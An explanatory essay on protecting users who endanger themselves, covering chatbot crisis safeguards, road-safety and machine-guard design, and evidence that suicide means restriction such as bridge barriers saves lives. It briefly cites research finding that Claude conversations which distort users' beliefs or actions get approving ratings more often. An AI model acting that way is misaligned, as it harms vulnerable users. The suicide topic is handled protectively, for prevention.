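# Protecting Users Who Are Adversarial to Their Own Safety

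## The user who endangers themselves, as a threat model

Anyone in crisis, or worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The online directory Find a Helpline lists services in other countries.

A threat model is a statement of who may cause harm, what they want, what they can do, and whom the defence protects. Security engineers write one before building a lock, a bank's login page or a content filter, because a defence that stops one kind of adversary can be useless against another. Most threat models have two parties, such as a burglar and a householder or a fraudster and a customer.

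A self-endangering user is a person whose own intended or likely actions put them at risk and who may work around safeguards to carry them out. Examples include a driver who leaves the seat belt off, a patient who hides symptoms from a doctor, and a person in despair who keeps pressing a chatbot for something it has refused. The defender cannot simply keep this adversary out, because the adversary is also the person the defender is trying to protect. The defender also cannot easily check the user's account, because often only the user knows what they intend.

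### Compared with third-party misuse

AI companies first focused on third-party misuse, which is the use of a product to harm someone other than the user. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Soon afterwards, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described the company's 120-day plan for new protections.

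The two kinds of adversary differ on almost every point that a threat model covers.

| | Third-party attacker | Self-endangering user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To harm someone else, or gain at their expense | Varies with the situation; often sits beside a wish for help |
| Persistence | Lasts while the expected gain exceeds the cost | May surge for hours and pass, or return for years |
| Knowledge | Has to learn about the victim and the defence | Already knows their own history, routines and household |
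| Who suffers the harm | Another person | The user, and those close to them |
| Who can consent | Only the victim, whom the attacker does not ask | The user, if the choice is informed and voluntary |
| Bans and deterrence | Can stop the attacker or raise the cost | Deter little, and may cut off help |
| Success for the defender | The attempt fails and the attacker goes away | The person lives, comes to less harm and stays in contact |

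Consent is the most difficult issue when users endanger themselves. A defender can justify stopping a poisoner without a theory of autonomy, because the victim never consented. A person who endangers themselves may have consented, so the defender has to judge how much weight that consent deserves, based on whether the person is an adult, understands the danger, and would make the same choice next week.

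A single defence can also perform differently against the two threats, so testing it against one doesn't reliably show how well it works against the other. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help the chatbot notice danger that builds up gradually. In internal tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, safe responses from the model then in general use improved more for harm to others (52%) than for suicide and self-harm (39%).

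### Why a ban can stop an attacker and abandon a person at risk

OpenAI already treats users who threaten others differently from users who may harm themselves. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when reviewers find that someone has used ChatGPT to plan violence, the company aims to revoke their access immediately. It may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and it notifies police when the risk to others is imminent and credible. A user at risk of self-harm is referred to a helpline or emergency service and encouraged to contact a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy.

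A ban makes sense against an attacker because it removes a tool the attacker wants and takes nothing from the intended victim. When users endanger themselves, a ban takes the account from the person the company meant to protect. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argue that cutting off a conversation may abandon a user in a moment of crisis, and that this may itself be a harm. For some users, the chatbot is the only confidant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who had not told her therapist, parents or best friend about her suicidal thoughts. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Jennifer Lockman says that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes this would probably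 read a notice closing their account as confirmation.

Deterrence has a related problem. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. The threat of a ban would give them another reason to keep quiet, so a defender who depends on disclosure would learn of fewer cases.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew long, so keeping a conversation open does not guarantee that it stays safe. Saltz and Leibowicz present abandonment as a possible harm but do not estimate how often it happens. A pause, or a limit on one function, might sometimes protect a user better than continuing the conversation, and a pause, unlike a permanent ban, leaves the user a way back to help.

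Company rules do not always distinguish users who endanger themselves from users who endanger others. OpenAI lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among the uses it may prohibit, alongside terrorism and weapons development. Read literally, that covers a despairing person as well as a bomb-maker, and reviewers have to work out which one they are dealing with.

### Mixed wishes

The word "adversarial" describes how someone acts towards a safeguard. It is not a judgment of the person, and it may apply only briefly. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that suicidal risk is neither binary nor steadily rising, and that people move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within one conversation. Someone can resist a protection and be glad of it a few hours later, and can want to die and want help within the same hour.

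The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs a suicide prevention nonprofit whose focus groups asked people who live with suicidal thoughts how chatbots could serve them better. NPR reports that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly, for times when the thoughts became overwhelming. The same people could later resist the safeguard they had helped design.

### Five situations

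Users who fit the definition don't all need the same protection. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle mental health crises, scored suicidal ideation, self-harm, risk-taking and violent thoughts as separate categories. It rated 5.26% of the replies from gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as inappropriate or harmful in the risk-taking category, against 1.68% for self-harm and 1.23% for suicidal ideation. The Chinese model deepseek-v3.2 did worst on self-harm, at 1.92%, and stayed under 1% in every other category. The categories ranked differently for the two models, so a good score in one category is weak evidence of a good score in another. This difference in ranking matters more than the rates themselves, because newer models have since replaced both.

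In an acute suicidal crisis the danger is immediate but may pass, so a protection that only delays an attempt can be very valuable. But it is hard to predict who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Measures applied to everyone at high risk will therefore mostly affect people who would have lived anyway, which is a reason to choose measures they can tolerate.

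Repeated self-injury differs from a suicide attempt in that the person deliberately injures their own body without intending to die. Past self-injury is still one of the more reliable indicators of later suicide risk, but clinicians respond to the two differently. Dialectical behaviour therapy, developed by the psychologist Marsha Linehan, offers people who self-injure other ways of coping with distress, while suicidal thoughts may call for a more intensive written safety plan. A chatbot that treats every mention of self-injury as a suicidal emergency will misread many users and may teach them to stop mentioning it.

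Harm from an addiction or an eating disorder tends to build up over months, and a single request can look like an ordinary question about dieting. The person may want both to stop and to carry on. Anthropic found that its chatbot Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations. When it did, this was typically for safety reasons, such as refusing to give dangerous weight-loss advice. In its safeguards for under-18s, OpenAI lists eating disorders as a separate risk area from self-harm and dangerous activities.

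Impaired judgement covers states such as psychosis, which alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, and mania, which can bring grandiose ideas, high energy and a reduced need for sleep. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. This person does not want to come to harm and could honestly deny having suicidal thoughts. Their driving would also endanger everyone else on the road, so this category overlaps with harm to others.

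The last situation is a settled adult choice to take a risk. An experienced mountaineer who has understood the dangers for years and still wants to climb is not in crisis, and whether anyone should interfere is more a moral question than a clinical one. In philosophy, soft paternalism means interfering with a person for their own good only when their choice is not informed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism means interfering even when it is both. A soft paternalist would have grounds to step in during a manic episode, but only a hard paternalist would stop the mountaineer from climbing.

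In practice the situations overlap, and one person can pass through several of them. A few lines of text may not be enough to tell which one applies.

### How many people are at risk

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which estimated that in a given week around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, those shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some users showed more than one kind of risk, so the two numbers cannot be added to get a total.

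These are rough estimates, as OpenAI noted. When an event is this rare, small changes in measurement greatly affect the result, and a detector that finds a useful share of real cases will also flag people who are in no danger. If a detector wrongly flagged one safe user in a thousand and no one corrected for the errors, they would come to about 0.1% of all users, two thirds of the reported 0.15%.

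The opposite error matters more for this threat model. The 0.15% covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out anyone who conceals their intent. It also includes many people who speak openly about their danger and never try to get past a safeguard. The published shares do not show whether the number of people at risk who also work around protections is far smaller than a million or, given how much goes undisclosed, not so small.

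Later figures have not replaced the estimate. In September 2026 NPR, still using the 2025 data, reported that more than a million weekly ChatGPT users discuss suicide and self-harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai and found evidence of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's share, which is about half as large, because the study counted conversations while OpenAI counted users, and because vulnerability is a much wider category than suicidal planning.

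In the same study, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A product team that judged its protections by user ratings might conclude that they were getting in the way.

### Kinds of protection, and the limits of comparing them

Work on this problem began long before chatbots, and several of its terms come from road safety and public health. A passive protection works without any action by the person it protects, as an airbag does. An active protection works only if the person does something each time, such as fastening a manual seat belt. Passive protections suit self-endangering users better because they require no cooperation. A non-bypassable protection is also designed so that the protected person cannot switch it off or talk their way past it, though real products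 achieve this only to a degree.

Means restriction makes a lethal method of suicide harder to reach or less lethal. The standard worry is substitution, where people switch to another method, place or product when one becomes unavailable. How much substitution matters depends partly on case fatality, the share of attempts by a given method that end in death. If people switch to a method with a lower case fatality, deaths can fall even when the number of attempts stays the same.

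Other approaches leave the person more control. Harm reduction lowers the damage a risky behaviour does without requiring the person to stop. With precommitment, a person restricts their own later choices, usually at a calmer moment.

A safeguard that works in one field may not work in another. A physical safeguard acts on bodies and objects, and works the same whatever the user says. A medical safeguard usually involves a professional who can examine the patient, follow up, and be held accountable for the outcome. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians have a duty of care with enforceable legal limits, which AI systems lack. They also note that most AI systems have no access to a person's history of attempts or self-injury, the strongest predictor there is. A conversational safeguard relies mainly on the user's own words, and the user can switch to a different product within seconds.

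Studies of physical safeguards can count deaths and injuries, but the evidence for chatbots is usually a score for their replies. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations, up from 77%. The clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and better replies do not necessarily mean that users come to less harm.

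Findings about referral in clinical care may not apply to chatbots. In a warm handoff, a care provider personally connects a patient to the next service. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a banner in Claude that draws on a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The banner can reach people at any hour, including those no clinic ever sees. But it is much closer to electronic referral than to a warm handoff, and the research on handoffs cannot show how many people who see the banner go on to call.

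## Safety devices that do not need the user's cooperation

Much of what engineers know about protecting people who will not protect themselves comes from road safety. William Haddon, a physician who led the US government's highway safety agency and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, developed the field's basic theory.

### Injury as energy reaching the body

Haddon approached injury the way doctors approach infection, in which an agent such as a virus passes to a human host. For injury, the agent is energy. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) explains that this energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical, electrical or ionizing radiation, and that it damages the body when it arrives in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand. A safety engineer may therefore be able to prevent injuries without stopping people from making mistakes,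 by slowing the energy down, spreading it out or keeping it away from them.

In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, from the late 1960s, Haddon divided a road injury into three phases. Before the crash, drunk driving, blowouts and badly designed roads make a collision more likely. During the crash, the car's design largely determines whether anyone gets hurt and how badly. For decades, steering shafts had pointed at the driver's chest like a spear. After the crash, survival may depend on whether the ambulance crew knows first aid. Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would at some point be in a crash that injured someone against its interior, so it made no sense to design cars as if they would never crash.

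*Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) applied the same phases to polio. Before the vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools during epidemics. Vaccination protects a child who is exposed to the virus anyway, and rehabilitation helps one who has already fallen ill.

Haddon also drew up ten strategies against injury, which *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists in this order. The examples come mostly from Haddon and Baker.

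| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard | Not manufacturing a dangerous toy |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Cars with a lower top speed |
| 3. Prevent its release | Fuel tanks that do not spill in a crash |
| 4. Change the rate or distribution of its release | Cloth that burns slowly |
| 5. Separate people from it in space or time | Pavements, and traffic lights that give pedestrians their own turn |
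| 6. Put a barrier in between | A guardrail in front of a concrete pillar |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Signposts that give way when a car hits them |
| 8. Make people more resistant | Treating osteoporosis, so that bones break less easily |
| 9. Counter the damage already done | Fast rescue and emergency care |
| 10. Stabilise, heal and rehabilitate | Long-term treatment after a spinal injury |

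A barrier at a suicide site is an example of the sixth strategy. Runyan and Baker note that most of the ten strategies are passive because they change people's surroundings.

### Why Haddon preferred passive protection

Baker and Haddon used drinking water to explain the preference for protection that does not need the user's cooperation. Purifying a city's supply protects everybody who drinks it, while telling households to boil their water protects only the people who do so, and only on the days they remember.

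They also had evidence that persuasion had little effect. Researchers showed a professionally made television campaign for seat belts on only one of a community's two cable networks. The campaign, which would have cost about seven million dollars to run nationally, did not increase belt use.

Passive protection also works without anyone having to determine the user's intent, which may be its most important advantage for users who endanger themselves. Baker and Haddon point out that airbags and guardrails save lives whatever caused the crash, including ice, brake failure, drink or the driver's own intention.

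By the mid-1970s some advocates were putting the case for passive measures in absolute terms. Kelley (1975) titled a paper *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death* and accused carmakers of too often choosing active measures when the rules allowed either.

### When an active protection saves more lives

A passive device reaches more people, but it may do less for each of them. *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (1991), by the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, separates two measures that are easy to confuse. Effectiveness when used is the percentage by which deaths would fall if everyone in a group went from not using a device to using it and nothing else changed. Field effectiveness also takes account of how many people use it. In its simplest form:

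share of deaths prevented = rate of use × effectiveness when used

Belts score much higher than airbags on the second factor. When a car hits a wall at 30 mph, an unbelted driver keeps moving at nearly that speed and strikes the steering wheel about a tenth of a second later, when the passenger compartment has almost stopped. A belt makes the driver slow down with the compartment while the front of the car crumples. It also keeps the driver inside the car. An airbag cushions the impact too, but mainly in frontal crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation told Congress that airbags lowered a driver's risk of death by 31% in purely frontal crashes and by 11% in all crashes.

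Most of the figures for the formula come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) puts the effectiveness of lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of cars at 45%, and that of frontal airbags at 14% when the occupant wears no belt. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts belt use at 91.3%. For the 1970s, the table uses 15%, because the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies to increase belt use, describes observed rates in the teens. The table also assumes that every car has airbags.

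| Protection | Rate of use | Effectiveness when used | Share of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual belts, 1970s | 15% | 45% | 7% |
| Airbags without belts | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| Manual belts, 2025 | 91.3% | 45% | 41% |

At 1970s rates of belt use, airbags would have saved about twice as many lives as belts. Today belts save about three times as many as airbags alone would. Belts save more lives once belt use passes 31%, which is the airbag's effectiveness at preventing deaths (14%) divided by the belt's (45%).

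Cars now have both seat belts and airbags. NHTSA estimates that an airbag lowers a belted occupant's risk of death by a further 11%. On these figures, belts and airbags together would prevent about 48% of deaths at today's rate of belt use.

### Evans's criticism of US airbag policy

In the 1970s, US regulators had to choose between pushing for airbags and pushing for belt use. *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* (Evans, 2004) argues that they chose badly because they relied on a wrong estimate of how well airbags work. NHTSA justified its 1977 airbag requirement by estimating that airbags would cut deaths among unbelted occupants by 40%. If that were correct, belts would save more lives than airbags only once more than 89% of people wore them, a rate the United States did not reach until 2016.

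Evans objects that the estimate was never plausible. Airbags inflate only in frontal crashes, which account for about half of deaths, so to meet the estimate they would have had to prevent about 80% of the deaths in those crashes. A General Motors panel had already reviewed the records of 706 people who died and concluded that airbags would have saved 18% of those in front seats. Evans thinks even 18% was too high, because the panel looked only at people who had already died and so could not count anyone an airbag might have killed.

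According to Evans, airbag campaigners saw belt laws as a threat and so delayed them. Ontario's belt law took effect in January 1976, but the first in the United States, New York's, did not take effect until December 1984. Airbags also turned out to need a good deal of cooperation from users. By July 2003, they had killed 144 children in crashes that would otherwise have done little or no serious harm. Parents had to learn to put children in the back seat, and short drivers had to learn to sit further from the wheel.

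Evans, who worked for many years at General Motors, calculates that about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died between 1979 and 2002 if US death rates had fallen as fast as those in Britain, Canada and Australia. The arithmetic is sound, but blaming airbag policy and the lawyers behind it for the slower fall is, as Evans concedes, a matter of judgement.

The airbag rule also helped bring about the belt laws that Evans wanted. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole offered to drop the requirement for automatic protection if, by April 1989, state belt laws covered two thirds of the population. Carmakers, who wanted to avoid the requirement, lobbied hard for the laws. The states missed the threshold, but the Transportation Research Board reports that by 1992 belt laws covered 93% of the population.

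### The people who still refuse

People who do not wear belts crash more than people who do, but the formula assumes that both groups are equally likely to crash. *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* (Evans, 1987) used a crash rate for non-users 53% higher than the rate for users. When belt use rises, the non-users who start wearing belts tend to be the safer drivers in that group, which Evans calls selective recruitment. Early gains in belt use therefore save fewer lives than the formula predicts, and the last gains save more.

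The same difference can mislead researchers. Some have compared belt use among drivers who died with belt use among all drivers and concluded that belts are as much as 90% effective. But part of the gap in belt use exists because belted drivers have fewer and milder crashes. Comparing people in the same crashed car avoids most of this problem.

Recent US figures suggest that people who still refuse to wear seat belts are in potentially fatal crashes more often than people who wear them. In 2024, 91.2% of front-seat occupants wore belts in daytime observations. If belted and unbelted people were in equally dangerous crashes equally often, about 15% of those who died in front seats in the daytime would have been unbelted. The actual share was 39.7%, which would require unbelted people to be in potentially fatal crashes roughly three to four times as often as belted people. This estimate is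 rough, partly because belts are more effective in pickups and SUVs than in cars. Across all seats and hours, NHTSA found that 48% of the people who died in passenger vehicles in 2024 were unrestrained.

This supports Haddon's preference on narrower but firmer grounds. Getting people to wear belts saves more lives across the whole population than airbags do, but belts prevent no deaths among people who will not wear them. The airbag's 14% is most valuable to those people.

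### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers could cancel out the benefit of safety devices by driving less carefully. If a safer car makes a crash less dangerous for them, they may go faster or pay less attention, which also puts pedestrians in more danger. Peltzman concluded that this response, now known as risk compensation, had offset the lives saved by US car safety rules.

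Later evidence does not support an effect that large. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use across the United States. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen along with belt use. The paper found no significant sign of this, and total traffic deaths fell. The fall was smaller than NHTSA had assumed. Less careful driving, as Peltzman proposed, could explain part of the difference, but so could selective recruitment.

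Risk compensation also requires people to notice that they are safer. Evans gives the example of the collapsible steering column, which protects drivers. Most of them do not know it is there, so they can hardly take extra risks because of it. The objection is stronger for protections that people can see or that companies advertise.

### The 1974 ignition interlock

American regulators once came close to making seat belts impossible to bypass. From January 1972, NHTSA let carmakers choose between passive restraints and a warning light with a buzzer, and nearly all chose the light and buzzer. A study of privately owned cars found that these warnings had no significant effect on belt use.

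When it became clear that passive restraints would arrive late, NHTSA required ignition interlocks as a stopgap in all new 1974 models from August 15, 1973. The interlock was meant to stop the car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A warning also sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand to test the interlock. People driving rental cars wore belts on 23% of trips without any device, about half of trips with a buzzer and light, and 56% of trips with the interlock. The difference between the interlock and the buzzers was not significant. About a third of the drivers in each group that had a device said they would disconnect it in their own car, so NHTSA had some warning that drivers would disable the interlock.

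The interlock raised belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wearing at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. A later NHTSA survey of 19 cities found about 67% and 28%. Even so, between a third and two fifths of drivers in the 1974 cars wore no belt. Belt use later fell as many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock.

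Even with that many drivers not cooperating, the interlock could still have been a good safeguard in terms of lives saved. At 59% use, the formula gives about 27% of deaths prevented, nearly twice the figure for airbags. This estimate is somewhat high because some of those drivers wore only the lap belt. But the interlock also needed political support, and it lasted little more than a year.

The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974, which became law on October 27, barred federal standards from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that ran for longer than eight seconds, or from accepting either as a way to comply. The backlash against the interlock also led Congress to give itself the power to veto any standard that required a restraint other than a belt, such as an airbag.

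In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments*, President Ford (1974) described the interlock's aim as laudable but called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". People raise similar objections to belt laws. In the same statement, Ford urged all Americans to buckle up.

People seem to have disliked compulsion more than protection. In a 1978 national survey, respondents preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over any policy that forced them to act. But the automatic belts that followed had to be easy to disconnect. General Motors fitted one that swung into place with the door. Occupants almost always unlatched it and used it as an ordinary belt, although belt use still rose. Other designs automated only the shoulder belt, and occupants who forgot to fasten the lap belt risked sliding out of position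 in a crash.

### Reminders that do not stop

After the interlock, new cars came with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. A study of rental cars in Phoenix found that 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version wore seat belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that duration.

In 2012, Congress loosened the law, which had ruled out both interlocks and longer buzzers. As of late 2024, the U.S. Code section *Nonuse of safety belts* barred only safety standards that require an interlock. Regulators may now require a longer warning, and manufacturers may choose to install an interlock.

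Persistent reminders have done much better than the short chime. *Intelligent Seat Belt Reminders* (Lie et al., 2008) found that 97.5% of observed drivers in several European countries wore belts in cars with an advanced reminder, compared with 85.8% in cars without one. Some of that difference may come from the kind of people who buy newer cars.

*The Effects of Persistent Audible Seat Belt Reminders and a Speed-Limiting Interlock* (2019) is a more direct test. Kidd and Singer lent cars to Americans who admitted that they did not always buckle up. A reminder that sounded for at least 90 seconds raised their belt use by about a third compared with an intermittent one, and an interlock that held the car to a low speed raised it by about as much.

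A driver can still refuse to wear a seat belt, but has to put up with the noise of the reminder. If the driver leaves the belt off because it is a nuisance, the reminder makes going without it more of a nuisance than wearing it. The reminder would have much less effect on a driver with a strong reason not to wear one.

### Machine guards and the motive to defeat them

Similarly, many factory machines have an interlock that stops the moving parts when a worker opens the guard, but workers often bypass it. In a 2006 survey, HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed some or all of the time.

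ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, makes designers responsible for addressing attempts to defeat a guard. The designer first considers whether anyone has a motive to do so. A form in the standard's annex lists the tasks that people do at the machine, such as setting it up, clearing a fault or cleaning it. For each task, the designer records whether it is possible with the guard working as intended, and what a worker might gain by defeating the guard, such as speed, a better view of the work or less physical effort.

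If workers have a motive to defeat a machine's guard, the designer should try to remove that motive, for example by adding a slow, controlled mode for setting up the machine with the guard open. If some motive remains, the designer also has to make the guard harder to defeat. If the designer only made the guard harder to defeat, workers would have the same reason to get past it and would get more practice at trying.

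The 1974 interlock would probably have failed this assessment. It prevented people from driving unbelted but did not address their reasons for wanting to. The Transportation Research Board notes that a driver could not even let the engine idle, or move the car at low speed, without a belt on. The belts were also awkward. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety* (Waters, Macnabb and Brown, 1998) describes how US manufacturers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts with two buckles, when European cars already had self-adjusting belts much like today's. A driver who wore the American shoulder belt often could not reach the dashboard controls.

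Canada relied on belt laws instead of requiring the interlock. Waters and colleagues report that by the late 1990s about 60% of Americans wore belts, while rates in Canada, Australia and western Europe were near or above 90%. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of better belts or different public attitudes.

Most of the people in this evidence wanted convenience and did not want to get hurt. In the 1978 survey, people who seldom wore seat belts called them confining and uncomfortable, and many non-users believed that belts were dangerous. A machinist who defeats a guard usually wants to finish the job. Making a safeguard comfortable and convenient removes most of their reason to resist it.

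Someone in a suicidal crisis has a different reason for getting past a safeguard, one that a more comfortable belt does not address. Designers can still ask what this person would gain by doing so. If it is relief from distress, removing the motive means treating the distress, which may take longer than the crisis allows. Until then, protection has to come from limiting the opportunity for self-harm.

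## Restricting access to lethal means: the evidence

To find out whether means restriction saves lives, researchers count both suicides by the restricted method and all suicides. Suicides by the restricted method can fall while the total does not, either because people switch to another method or because suicide is rising for unrelated reasons.

The widest survey of this work is *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review of 20 systematic reviews that together covered 179 separate studies from 32 countries.

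### How far to trust the reviews

Steeg and colleagues registered their plan in advance, screened 4,503 titles, and graded each review with AMSTAR-2, a standard checklist for judging how carefully a review was done. One critical weakness lowers a review's rating to moderate, and two or more lower it to critically low. Twelve of the 20 reviews were rated critically low.

The checklist measures how reviewers did their work, not whether they reached the right answer, so the label sounds worse than it is. Reviewers most often had not registered a protocol before starting, or had not given a reason for each study they excluded. Four of the twelve reviews were published before the main register of protocols opened in 2011 or within two years afterward, and would have been rated moderate if not for the missing registration. Still, reviewers without a protocol can change their question after seeing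 the results. Steeg and colleagues did not grade the 179 underlying studies themselves, so even a highly rated review may rest on weak ones.

Repetition is a bigger problem for one type of restriction. Ten of the reviews cover barriers at places where people jump, but they draw on only 22 studies. Steeg and colleagues measured the repetition with a statistic called the corrected covered area:

overlap = (N − r) / (r × c − r)

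Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different studies, and N is the total number of studies across all the reviews, counting repeats. The result is 0% if no study appears in more than one review and 100% if every review includes every study. The overlap for barriers was 35%, and anything above 15% counts as very high. At 35%, the average study appears in about four of the ten reviews, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent findings would be. The overlap was 8% for pesticides and 4% for both medicines and firearms.

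### Telling an effect from a trend

Most studies in this field compare suicide rates before and after a restriction. This can mislead if the rate was already changing. Suppose that suicides by some method were falling by 5% a year when a government passed a law that had no effect. Five years later the rate would be about 23% lower, and a simple comparison would make the law look effective.

An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by estimating the trend before the restriction and projecting it forward. A common version is:

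log(rate) = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T)

In this equation, t is time, T is the date of the restriction, A is 0 before that date and 1 after it, and b is the existing trend. If the restriction worked, its effect appears as a sudden drop (c), a steeper decline (d), or both. The method cannot separate this effect from that of another event at the same time, such as a recession or a new treatment.

Few researchers have used it. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons and found four that used it, all about medicines in England and Wales. Most of the others partly accounted for earlier trends, but less rigorously.

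Another check is to see what happens when a protection is removed. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) describes a city bridge in Australasia whose safety barriers were removed in 1996, after 60 years. Suicides there rose immediately and substantially. A background trend could explain that only if it turned upwards just as the barriers came down.

Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, but they are rare. A national law applies to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group, and few officials would agree to leave half the dangerous sites in a study unprotected. Suicide is also too uncommon for a small trial to detect an effect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million people in each group for a year.

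### Barriers at bridges and stations

Steeg and colleagues rated only one review of barriers high, a Cochrane review that pooled 12 studies. Its rate ratio (the rate of deaths at a site after the change divided by the rate before) was 0.09, a fall of 91%. The 95% confidence interval was 0.03 to 0.27, which corresponds to a fall of between 73% and 97%.

The results behind this average varied widely. About 88% of the variation reflected real differences between the sites or studies, and the rest was chance. The fall at the next bridge to get a barrier could therefore be noticeably larger or smaller than 91%. Three other pooled estimates range from roughly 75% to 93%, although they include many of the same bridges. The studies are observational, but it's hard to think of another explanation for falls this large at a single site, so the main finding looks secure.

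The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco is a new case. Its operator finished a steel net along the full length of the bridge in January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, used the operator's monthly records from January 2000 to December 2024:

| Period | Suicides per month | Change from before |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 2.48 | |
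| During installation | 1.83 | −26% |
| First year after completion | 0.67 | −73% |

Rodríguez (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%*, reports that deaths fell from eight in 2024 to four in 2025, the net's second year, with none from June to December. The average before the net was about 30 a year.

Shin and colleagues did not adjust for trends, and suicides at the bridge had been declining since a peak in 2013, so a comparison with the long-run average makes the effect look larger. But even compared with the lower figure of about 22 deaths a year during installation, deaths were 64% lower in 2024 and 82% lower in 2025.

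Fewer people may also be going to the bridge in a crisis. SFist's *Two years in, Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention nets* (2026) reports 94 abandoned attempts in 2025, mostly after someone intervened, and calls this about half the annual average. That is true of recent years, but Shin and colleagues' data show about 99 interventions a year from 2000 to mid-2018, so the 2025 figure is low only compared with the years just before it. The number also depends on how many staff are on the bridge and how well they are trained.

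The Golden Gate Bridge District's *Suicide Deterrent Net* gives the net's cost as about $224 million. Rodríguez quotes a man who survived a suicide attempt at the bridge and thinks the money should have gone to mental health care. In the net's first two years, 48 fewer people died at the bridge than expected from the earlier average. If none of those people died elsewhere, the net has cost about $4.7 million per life saved so far, and that figure falls every year the net stands.

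Shin and colleagues could not check whether people died elsewhere. Researchers studying other bridges have tried to, with mixed results. Barriers on the Clifton suspension bridge in Bristol halved deaths there, from eight a year to four. *Effect of barriers on the Clifton suspension bridge* found that the suicide rate in the surrounding area went from 11.2 to 10.5 per 100,000, a change small enough to be due to chance. In Melbourne, *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) found no deaths at the West Gate Bridge after it got a barrier, and a 65% fall in suicides by jumping at all locations in the state of Victoria. Part of that fall was at other bridges, which is hard to attribute to the West Gate barrier.

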